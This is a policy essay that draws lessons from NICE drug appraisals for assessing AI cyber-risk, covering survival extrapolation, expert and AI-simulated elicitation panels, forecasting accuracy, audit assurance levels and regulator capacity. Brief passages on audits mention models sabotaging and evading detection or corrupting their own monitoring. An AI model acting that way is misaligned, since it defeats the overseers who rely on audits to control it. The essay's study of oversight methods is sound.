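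For many drugs, the most important choice that fixed methods leave open is how to project survival beyond the trial. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* found that every NICE appraisal of a cancer treatment between 2011 and 2017 involved such a projection. On average, the appraisals had 2.9 years of evidence on how well the treatment worked and projected survival to 25.2 years. NICE can't prescribe one curve for every disease. According to *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, the choice of curve is routinely disputed and often influences the outcome.

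In NICE's appraisal of the cancer drug pembrolizumab for tumours of the oesophagus, the committee found four survival projections credible, so a company could have chosen any of them without breaking a rule. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* reports that the estimated gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs per patient across the four. If the drug added a hypothetical £25,000 to the cost of care, each QALY would cost between about £23,400 and £50,000, depending on the projection.

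Better data could later show which projection was closest. NICE rigorously reappraises drugs first funded through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which allows time to collect more evidence. But its other reviews, typically due after three years, are rarely comprehensive, so many projections go unchecked and companies run little risk of being embarrassed by an optimistic one.

Surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, leave a similar gap, because someone must still judge whether the evidence linking them to survival is good enough. Companies have had more success with arguments based on surrogates than with requests for a lower discount rate. In the same ABPI report that found no fully granted exceptions to the reference case, companies reported that these arguments had a high acceptance rate.

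Companies and reviewers also disagree about whether trial patients resemble the people who will get the drug. *Exploring uncertainty and use of real-world data* identified 27 NICE appraisals in which the assessment group saw high uncertainty about this kind of question. The main concern was often that the patients might differ, for example in the treatments they had before the trial.

No comparable studies of AI developers appear to exist, so the parallels in the next table are inferences from the health evidence.

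| Open choice for a drug | AI equivalent | How a developer could lower its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after the trial ends | Misuse after testing ends, as people find better prompts and tools | Assume that the system never becomes more useful to attackers |
| How long the drug keeps working | How long the safeguards keep working | Assume that nobody finds a new way around them |
| The link between a surrogate and survival | The link between test scores and real attacks | Assume that success in a test rarely carries over |
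| Whether trial patients resemble other patients | Whether people in a trial resemble real attackers | Test novices and assume that skilled attackers gain no more |
| How well the comparator works | What attackers achieve without the system | Assume that they already do well |

Test scores could give a developer a lot of room. Suppose its system completes a simulated attack in 30% of attempts, and the developer assumes that one in ten of these successes would carry over to a real power company. Each of the twenty groups then has a 3% chance, and the uplift is €40 million a year. If the developer assumes one in twenty, the chance falls to 1.5% and:

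20 × (0.015 − 0.01) × €100 million = €10 million

Halving one assumption cuts the uplift by three-quarters, because the 1% chance without AI stays the same. A regulator could take the choice away from developers by prescribing a single conversion rate, but if that rate was wrong, every estimate would be wrong in the same direction.

### Whether the discipline comes from the rules or the reviewers

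Fixing some choices reduces the room for steering only if companies don't compensate with the others. Suppose an estimate is the product of four inputs, and a company can defend setting each one 1.5 times lower than a neutral expert would. It can then lower the estimate by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the regulator fixes two of the inputs, that factor falls to 1.5² = 2.25. But if the company then sets each of the other two at half the neutral expert's value, the factor rises to 4.

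The Japanese data are weak evidence of this. In the system's first three years, companies and reviewers disagreed about a drug's added benefit, or how to show it, for 50% of patient groups with conditions other than cancer. After Japan revised its guidelines in 2022, the share was 65%. Hirano and colleagues suggest that companies had gained experience and were trying new measures and methods. The reviewers may also have become stricter, and the two periods together included only 53 patient groups.

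On the available evidence, reviewers do most of the correcting. NICE's review groups dealt with judgement calls in 89% of the reports that contained new analyses, and with breaches of the rules or best practice in only 18%. However, the second figure may be low because the reference case deters breaches. A company has little reason to use a discount rate it knows the committee will reject. No study has isolated this effect. Doing so would require comparing similar submissions to the same reviewers with and without a reference case.

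The rules also make the reviewers' work easier. Reviewers can correct a wrong discount rate, but they have to argue against an optimistic survival curve. When Chauhan and colleagues tried to find out which inputs explained the gap between companies' and university teams' estimates in NICE's early appraisals, they gave up because the models were too different. If an AI regulator let every developer build its own kind of model, and hired reviewers to build others, it could end up with two estimates and no clear reason why they differed.

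A reference case without reviewers would have a more serious weakness. Even if all developers reported uplift against the same comparator and over the same period, one that made optimistic assumptions about test scores would appear safer than a cautious competitor with an identical system. Officials might trust the ranking because everyone had followed the same rules. If a regulator could introduce only one of the two at first, it would probably learn more from independent reviewers with a working copy of each developer's model, provided it could find enough reviewers. It could then start by prescribing methods for the assumptions those reviewers had to correct most often.

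## Are expert estimates of AI risk reliable enough to use?

A reviewer who thinks a developer's assumption is too optimistic needs an alternative number, which will often come from experts too. Before relying on it, a regulator would want to know whether experts agree, whether they are right, and whether a structured procedure makes them more accurate. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since experts who have read the same reports may all make the same mistake, and even a well-run discussion can persuade a group to accept a wrong estimate.

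### Two groups of experts and one question

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues piloted the method behind SaferAI's cyber risk models. They asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large company if an AI model helped it. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts made an estimate for each of five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, from easiest to hardest, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the model could solve.

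The team invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop. Seven answered every question, and the team later removed the answers of two people who had misunderstood the questions. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task to give a first estimate, discuss it and give a second. On average, they estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35% and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

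The answers behind these averages are clearly split. The table shows the published answers for the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours.

| | First estimates | Second estimates | Mean after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the two group means grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals had limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals knew how to use a model well. If the team had run only one group, it would have reported a nearly unanimous answer of either 58% or 33%. The mean of all five answers is 48%, which none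 of the five experts gave.

Discussion probably corrected at least one mistake. On the easiest task, one expert first answered 75%, far above everyone else, and then changed the answer to 30%.

### What a reader of the pilot can check

The pilot's report is unusually open, so it makes a good test of the health reporting items described earlier.

| Item | Reported? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
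| Exact question | Yes | What defences the victim had and how much time the criminals had |
| Experts and how the team chose them | Mostly | Conflicts of interest; one named participant is also a co-author |
| Training and evidence | Partly | Details of the study behind the 25% baseline, which was still unpublished; any training about bias |
| Procedure | Yes | Little; the report gives the timing of each step |
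| Each expert's estimate, range and reasons | Partly | All the ranges and some of the reasons |
| Combining rule | Yes | The answers of the two people whom the team removed |
| Effect on the risk model's result | No | The pilot covered only one step of an attack |

Readers can recalculate the means or try medians instead, but they can't tell how unsure each expert was, because the team asked for a single probability without a range. The removed answers also seem to be missing from the published table, so readers can't check how much removing them changed the result.

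Readers also cannot tell what each expert assumed. During the workshop, participants asked how strong the victim's defences were and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, and the team noticed that people were making slightly different assumptions when they answered. Some of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because experts interpreted the question differently.

Survey organisers can misdescribe their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, regularly surveys AI experts and other forecasters. It revised its first report after a reader found that it had misdescribed a question with a "metaprediction" framing, in which people predict what others will conclude. The correction appears in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

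### Experts disagree most about quantities

For the later cyber models, Murray and colleagues asked nine experts about ransomware attacks on small companies. This was much more demanding than the pilot, because each expert had to give up to 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, over weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability of completing a step. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no obvious limit. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is a problem for a regulator because the model multiplies everything else by these quantities, and a regulator most needs to assess the most capable systems.

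Some answers suggest the task was too hard or too long. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else. They could still be right, since the group average may be far from the truth.

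### What "more than 5%" means in the study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to unemployment. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. They then saw the other experts' answers and reasons and could revise their own answers.

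Experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks if governments and companies added no new safeguards. If they took "pragmatic" measures, the average was still more than 5% for all 24 risks and more than 10% for five.

These numbers depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. The term could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally grave harm that is harder to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert on fraud may have been thinking of financial losses, while an expert on weapons may have been thinking of deaths, so two risks given the same probability may not be equally bad.

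The financial threshold is also quite low for some risks. Anterola and colleagues estimated that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year. AI would have to raise that by only a fifth to reach the $100 billion threshold in a single year. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that. The level below catastrophe still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level.

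The sample may have leaned toward people who were worried about AI. Some experts nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Each risk had 34 to 163 raters, who all considered themselves knowledgeable about it, and people may choose to study a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that their experts had no record of accurate forecasts.

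Such a record would be hard to build for this question because nobody has seen AI cause a million deaths. Cardiologists who estimate ten-year survival, by contrast, have seen many patients live or die, and people who study cybercrime at least have loss figures to start from. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

The averages can also mislead, because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes are. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 50%, the mean is 5.9%, far higher than most of them think. The researchers have published their data, so a regulator could also look at the medians and the spread.

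It would be tempting to add up the 24 risks. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

But one disaster could count under several headings, such as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. If the risks overlapped completely, the total would be no higher than the largest single figure, which was 12% with pragmatic measures. The survey didn't ask how the risks overlap, and its authors warn against inferring a total.

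The study may be more useful for ranking risks, although the ranking also depends on the question asked. Over-reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Unlike estimates of catastrophe, many forecasts about AI's abilities can already be scored. A 2022 tournament gathered forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on four questions about AI.

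| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results stem from rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

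Other evidence also suggests that most forecasters underestimate AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of forecasts from 2021 to 2023 in which machine learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

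AI has sometimes progressed faster than forecasters expected, even over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was right or fairly close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which the SaferAI panels used.

To forecast the pace of AI progress, a regulator would do better to ask AI specialists and extrapolate trends than to rely on superforecasters alone, and should expect those forecasts to underestimate it somewhat.

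This is much weaker evidence about estimates of harm. An expert can expect AI to pass a hacking test later than it does and still overestimate how many criminals will use it. The SaferAI panels partly avoid the first mistake because they ask what would happen if an AI could solve a certain task, so the answer doesn't depend on when the expert expects that. Their experts could still overestimate how many criminals would use the AI.

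The tournament also provides some of the best evidence that structured methods improve forecasts. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. The evidence that discussion helps is weaker. In the health experiments described earlier, people who changed their answers after seeing the group's answers were no more accurate than people who kept theirs.

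### Estimates of events that haven't happened

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero. If good short-term forecasters had held similar views about long-term risks, a regulator could have given their estimates more weight.

Waiting to see who is right is hardly better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years at 5% and another at 0.5%. If nothing happens, the evidence favours the second expert by a factor of:

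(1 − 0.005) ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05

Even if the risk stayed the same, it would take about 65 five-year periods without a catastrophe, or more than 300 years, for the evidence to favour the second expert by a factor of 20. A catastrophe would favour the first expert by a factor of ten, but the regulator would have had to decide before then.

A regulator can still build a record of experts' accuracy on questions that have answers sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. For a cyber risk model, experts could predict the number of ransomware attacks reported next year or the average ransom. Reported figures are incomplete, but they would test experts' estimates of the quantities on which they disagree most.

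### Three partial checks

Regulators could test AI experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does. Such tests would be better at identifying unreliable experts than at confirming reliable ones, because success on questions about past cyberattacks would be weak evidence of skill at predicting attacks that use future AI systems.

Experiments can check single steps of a risk model. For example, researchers could give 50 teams an AI model and ask them to build harmless test malware against realistic defences. If 29 teams succeeded, the true rate would probably be between about 44% and 71%. That result would support Group A's estimate in the pilot and be strong evidence against Group B's estimate of 33%. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift experiments for this reason.

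But these experiments can't realistically recreate a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target, and they measure only the AI systems available at the time, as Murray and colleagues point out in their later study. Experiments also can't show how many criminal groups will try an attack. They are therefore most useful for estimating the probabilities, on which experts already agree more closely, and least useful for estimating quantities such as the number of attackers.

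Sensitivity analysis can show whether a disagreement matters for the decision. Suppose that malware creation is one step in the attack on the power company, and that AI helps with no other step. Without AI, a 25% chance at this step gives each group a 1% chance overall. Group B's 33% would raise the overall chance to 1.32%, and Group A's 58% would raise it to about 2.33%. With twenty groups and €100 million of damage per success, the uplift is:

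Group B: 20 × (0.0132 − 0.01) × €100 million = €6.4 million a year

Group A: 20 × (0.0233 − 0.01) × €100 million ≈ €27 million a year

The system passes on either view if the regulator's limit is €50 million and fails on either view if it is €5 million. The estimates are good enough for both decisions, provided that the experts' range contains the truth. If the limit is €20 million, the system passes using the mean of all five answers, about €19 million, but fails using Group A's figure. The regulator would then have a good reason to pay for an experiment on this step before deciding.

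This works less well for catastrophes. With estimates of 0.5% and 5%, almost any sensible limit might fall between them, and no experiment could show which estimate is right. A regulator could still use the experts' reasons to find dangers and choose safeguards, but it shouldn't base a pass-or-fail decision on the average of their estimates.

### AI models as simulated experts

SaferAI simulated the experts for most of its scenarios because human panels are slow and few specialists have the time to take part. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) test simulated experts in more detail in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI cyber models.

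In one method, a single AI model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. The simulated experts give estimates and reasons in Delphi rounds, which an AI model also mediates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated experts, in a single round, on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other systems' scores. Without the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels' estimates were mostly noise, so the panels were using the information they received.

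Estimating a missing score from similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will try an attack, so Lorenz and Fritz treat passing their tests as necessary for a reliable method but not as proof of reliability. They also found that the ranges given by the simulated experts contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

On the questions from the malware pilot, the panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from the human experts in Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups, A and B, differed from each other by 17. Agreement with human experts is therefore an ambiguous test of a simulated panel, since a panel that closely matched Group A could not also match Group B.

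A clear advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can easily rerun them. In a replication of SaferAI's ransomware study, both AI panels gave surprisingly low figures for the ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The reasons the simulated experts gave showed that most had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, and the gap largely closed. A team that found the same confusion in a human panel might have to wait months to reconvene it.

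The five simulated experts do not give independent opinions, though. In the same replication, different personas on one AI model initially differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after mediation. The same persona on different AI models still differed by 4.4 points. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the persona, so a developer that reported agreement among "five experts" might be reporting output from one AI model.

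SaferAI's own comparison with human experts suggests that simulation works better for probabilities than for quantities. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Some of the simulated estimates also fell when the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes little sense because it could still do everything the weaker one could.

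AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

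Risk models need conditional forecasts, such as how many attacks would succeed if criminals had a certain AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

Using AI models to estimate how dangerous AI is is also somewhat circular. In SaferAI's risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench set the current level of hacking ability, and the same AI model was used to simulate the experts who estimated how much harm an AI at that level would cause. Nobody has shown that this biased the results. But if a model is wrong about what similar systems can do, the error could affect every simulated expert on the panel. A developer would also have an incentive to pick the model that gave the lowest estimate, or one it had trained itself.

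A regulator could reduce these problems by running the simulated panels itself, with fixed instructions and models from several developers. It could use the panels to estimate the many probabilities in a risk model, where their answers have stayed close to those of humans. The few available human experts could then concentrate on estimating the number of attackers and the damage they do.

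## Would developers comply, and could regulators keep up?

Expert panels can improve risk estimates only if developers run them properly and somebody checks the results. Most drug companies still don't use structured elicitation, even though NICE has preferred it since 2022 and in March 2025 NICE's academic advisers published Technical Support Document 26, on using the method to estimate long-term survival.

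*Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*, by Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues, covers 86 appraisals that NICE published between March 2025 and May 2026, after excluding 30 that ended early and three that followed a simpler process. Long-term survival was a key issue for the committee in 47 of the 86. Companies used structured elicitation to estimate it in four of those 47, and only one of the four cited the new document.

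Two studies from the same conference in November 2026 counted uses of expert elicitation differently. Gupta, Pedder and colleagues looked for any use in a single year (*Addressing Evidence Gaps Through Structured Expert Elicitation*), while Rupniewska, Mehboob and colleagues searched all of NICE's guidance up to June 2026 (*Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals*). Two earlier reviews cover the period before the new document had much effect. Forsyth (2025) covers cancer drugs, and *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, by Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues, covers submissions that mention "expert elicitation".

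| Study | Appraisals covered | Uses of structured elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Thurgar and colleagues | 47 with survival as a key issue, March 2025 to May 2026 | 4, all for survival |
| Gupta and colleagues | 77, June 2025 to June 2026 | 6, of which 3 for survival |
| Rupniewska and colleagues | All years to June 2026 | 29, of which 12 for survival or mortality |
| Forsyth | 35 on cancer, October 2023 to October 2024 | 4, all for survival |
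| Greaves and colleagues | 15 that mention expert elicitation, 2022 to 2025 | 5 |

Differences in scope and search method help explain why the counts differ. The first two studies cover nearly the same period, and the extra survival case in the first may come from the three months before the second begins. The figure of 29 is much higher because it includes every year and every kind of estimate, such as how often patients will need a hospital bed. Greaves and colleagues probably missed some panels because they searched for only one phrase. The most common method in the larger count was a modified Delphi, which a company may call only a "Delphi panel".

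All but Forsyth's review are conference abstracts, which give few details. Most of the people who wrote them work for consultancies, which could gain business if companies ran more panels. Forsyth's review is peer-reviewed, but it came from work that NICE funded for the new document.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that companies are increasingly adopting structured elicitation, but their sample covers only one year, so it can't show a trend. The count by Rupniewska and colleagues is better evidence of a long-term rise, since 27 of the 29 uses they found date from the past five years. It is too early to judge the effect of the 2025 document, because many companies in these samples would have written their submissions before it came out, although they had known NICE's general preference for much longer.

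### Why companies rarely run structured panels

None of these researchers surveyed companies about their reasons, so the explanations are mostly inferences. One is that a panel takes months to organise and needs a skilled facilitator.

Experts can also be scarce. Greaves and colleagues found one company that called structured elicitation infeasible because the disease was so rare. However, 13 of the 29 uses that Rupniewska and colleagues found were for rare or very rare conditions, where trials leave the largest gaps. A company that recruits only a few experts may also get little credit for its elicitation. In one of the four appraisals that Thurgar and colleagues identified, the external assessment group criticised the panel's small size.

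The most convincing explanation is that companies have a cheaper option. They can invite doctors to an advisory board, ask them about several issues in one meeting, and report which survival curve the doctors found plausible. Committees often accept this.

They have also accepted structured panels with serious gaps in their reporting. NICE recommended the drug in all four appraisals that Forsyth found. None of the public submissions explained how the company selected its experts, only one mentioned training them, and only one described how it combined their answers. One company used the experts' most likely values to check its survival curves and apparently ignored the experts' uncertainty. The committees may have seen more in confidential appendices. But if a poor panel leads to the same decision as a good one, companies have little reason to pay for a good one.

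### Does a preference without a penalty work?

The 47 appraisals suggest that a preference alone has little effect. In 43, the company did not use structured elicitation for survival, and Thurgar and colleagues found only two committees that called its absence a weakness. Companies that use it may benefit modestly. Rupniewska and colleagues found eight appraisals in which the committee discussed the elicitation, and in six the committee accepted the results at least in part.

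By contrast, nearly all companies use NICE's standard discount rate, because they gain nothing by ignoring it. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that companies asked for a different rate in ten of 112 appraisals, and the committee refused every time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because running a panel costs money, unlike changing a number in a spreadsheet.

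An AI regulator could create a penalty by setting a default. Suppose it assumes that thirty criminal groups a year will attack the power company unless a developer submits a properly documented panel that says otherwise. With the AI system each group has a 3% chance of success, and without it 1%, so the uplift is:

30 × (0.03 − 0.01) × €100 million = €60 million a year

If the limit is €50 million, a developer that expects its experts to say twenty groups, or €40 million, has a strong reason to pay for a panel. But a developer that expects them to say sixty groups would skip the panel and accept the default. The regulator would therefore have to set the default near the top of the plausible range, which would sometimes overestimate the risk from developers too small to afford a panel.

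### Reviews and releases on different clocks

A NICE appraisal usually takes most of a year from the company's invitation to the final guidance. In the ABPI sample, final guidance was more than six months late in 27 of 112 appraisals and more than a year late in 13. About half of the appraisals that went through the full process needed a second committee meeting.

AI developers release new models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 about six months later in November, and Mythos Preview about five months after that, in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by July its flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI kept up that pace, a nine-month review of GPT-5.5 that began on its release would end in January 2027, after OpenAI had released at least two newer flagships.

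Delay also matters because, by the end of a nine-month review, attackers might be able to download a model similar to the one under review, and no developer could withdraw it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

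Requiring approval before release could keep the regulator from reviewing obsolete models, but developers would have to wait. Neither a late review nor a nine-month delay seems workable for every release, so the regulator would need a shorter process for some.

NICE has a shorter process for drugs that should work about as well as a treatment it already recommends, at a similar or lower cost. The company compares costs and doesn't need a full model of patients' future health. Since NICE clarified this process in October 2023, every such case in the ABPI sample has needed only one committee meeting, or a decision by a few committee members outside a formal meeting. An AI regulator could offer a similar process for a model that does no better on dangerous tasks than one it has already reviewed, if the safeguards and access are the same.

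The form would need a fixed reference point. Suppose it allows each new model to add up to 10% more uplift than the one before. A system that starts at €40 million a year could reach €44 million, then €48.4 million, then €53.2 million on the third release. That is over the €50 million limit, but no developer would have submitted a full assessment of the increase. If the regulator instead compares every model with the last one that had a full review, the second release would need a new review.

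### Keeping the rules up to date

The rules can also become outdated. NICE used to revise its whole manual at long intervals and now changes one subject at a time, which it calls modular updating. Anyone can propose a change through an online form, which is open for about two months a year. A panel of senior NICE staff meets once to shortlist proposals and again to recommend topics. NICE accepts that work on a chosen topic may then take more than a year. It groups changes so that companies don't face constant revisions, though it can act faster in urgent cases.

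Yearly updates are too slow for some parts of an AI standard. The hacking benchmark Cybench, for example, became too easy for the best models in less than a year. If a regulator had written it into its rules, the test would have become nearly useless before the next yearly update.

However, not everything changes that quickly. A regulator could put the comparator, the time horizon and the format of the report in a core text and revise them about once a year after consultation. It could put the choice of tests, the computing budget for them and the shared estimates about attackers in an annex that staff can change within weeks. NICE makes a similar distinction. Its board must normally approve major departures from existing methods, its executives can approve minor ones, and corrections don't go through the selection panel.

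Individual risk estimates need updating too, and most participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted new evidence to trigger updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for outside audits. Each audit would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or lose status if one of them stopped being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters like a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor the system's everyday behaviour.

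It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in ability should be enough. Developers adjust their systems constantly, so a sensitive trigger would overwhelm reviewers, while a loose one would miss gradual changes. An assumption register would partly help, because the developer has already stated what would overturn its conclusion. In the power company example, a report of 24 active groups would reopen the assessment, but a new user interface would not.

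### AI Assurance Levels

Someone has to read and test all this. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor trusts much of what the company says, and at the highest, it assumes the company may be trying to deceive it. Their cost estimates are rough guesses.

| Level | Main access | Time and cost | What auditors could still miss |
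|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The system's answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed systems, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Several months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
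| AAL-3 | The inner workings of every model, training data, and any process or employee | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

AAL-2 is the closest to what NICE's external assessment groups do. Auditors at that level repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one the public uses, and verify most or all of the safety case. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in it. They did not expect the two higher levels before 2027 and were unsure even of that. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next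 goal for the most advanced developers.

The best assessments at the time, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, had reached only AAL-1. Most other assessors had only the access any customer has. They usually had a few weeks at most, and often only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. They depended on the company's goodwill for access, worked under confidential contracts that differed from company to company, and rarely rechecked a system after the company changed it. Older industries treat repeated checks, common standards and financial independence as normal.

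Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to gain if auditing grows. They also know first-hand how little access assessors get.

The levels describe how closely auditors look but don't specify which method the developer must use. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that a developer had run its hacking tests properly without asking why it had assumed twenty criminal groups. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for these audits. A reference case or reporting standard could supply some of these criteria, and the regulator could tell auditors to challenge the assumptions behind a risk estimate, as NICE's groups do.

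### What the EU, UK and US can check now

The EU has the strongest legal powers but a small staff. When enforcement began, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report from late September that put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people and found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement.

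A rough calculation with invented workloads suggests what 36 people could do. If ten companies each release three models a year, and four people need three months to review one properly, the work takes:

10 × 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 30 person-years a year

Only six people would be left for everything else, including incidents, guidance and legal disputes. If two people instead spent a week each checking that a report was complete, all thirty reports would take 60 person-weeks, or little more than one full-time job.

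Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical experience and fewer powers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and it has attracted skilled staff even though companies pay more. This weakens Brundage and colleagues' argument that governments struggle to hire and keep such people. But the institute has no legal power to demand access, so it could not enforce a reference case.

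The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a weaker position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that it is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It is formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An assessor that answers to politicians may find it hard to publish unwelcome results.

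Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check whether developers were following it.

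### What a small regulator could require first

The cheapest useful rule would require developers to submit a complete report, including the assumption register, every expert's answer, the method used to combine the answers, and a working copy of the risk model. A developer that already has a model and has kept records would need little beyond staff time to comply. One that has neither would have to spend more, but it would also have had little basis for its estimate. The regulator would need only a few people to check for missing items and send incomplete reports back.

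Returning a report has more force where a developer needs approval, because the release has to wait. In the EU, the release doesn't have to wait, so the AI Office would have to rely on formal requests and the threat of fines. It has started to use formal requests. Those it sent in August included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative.

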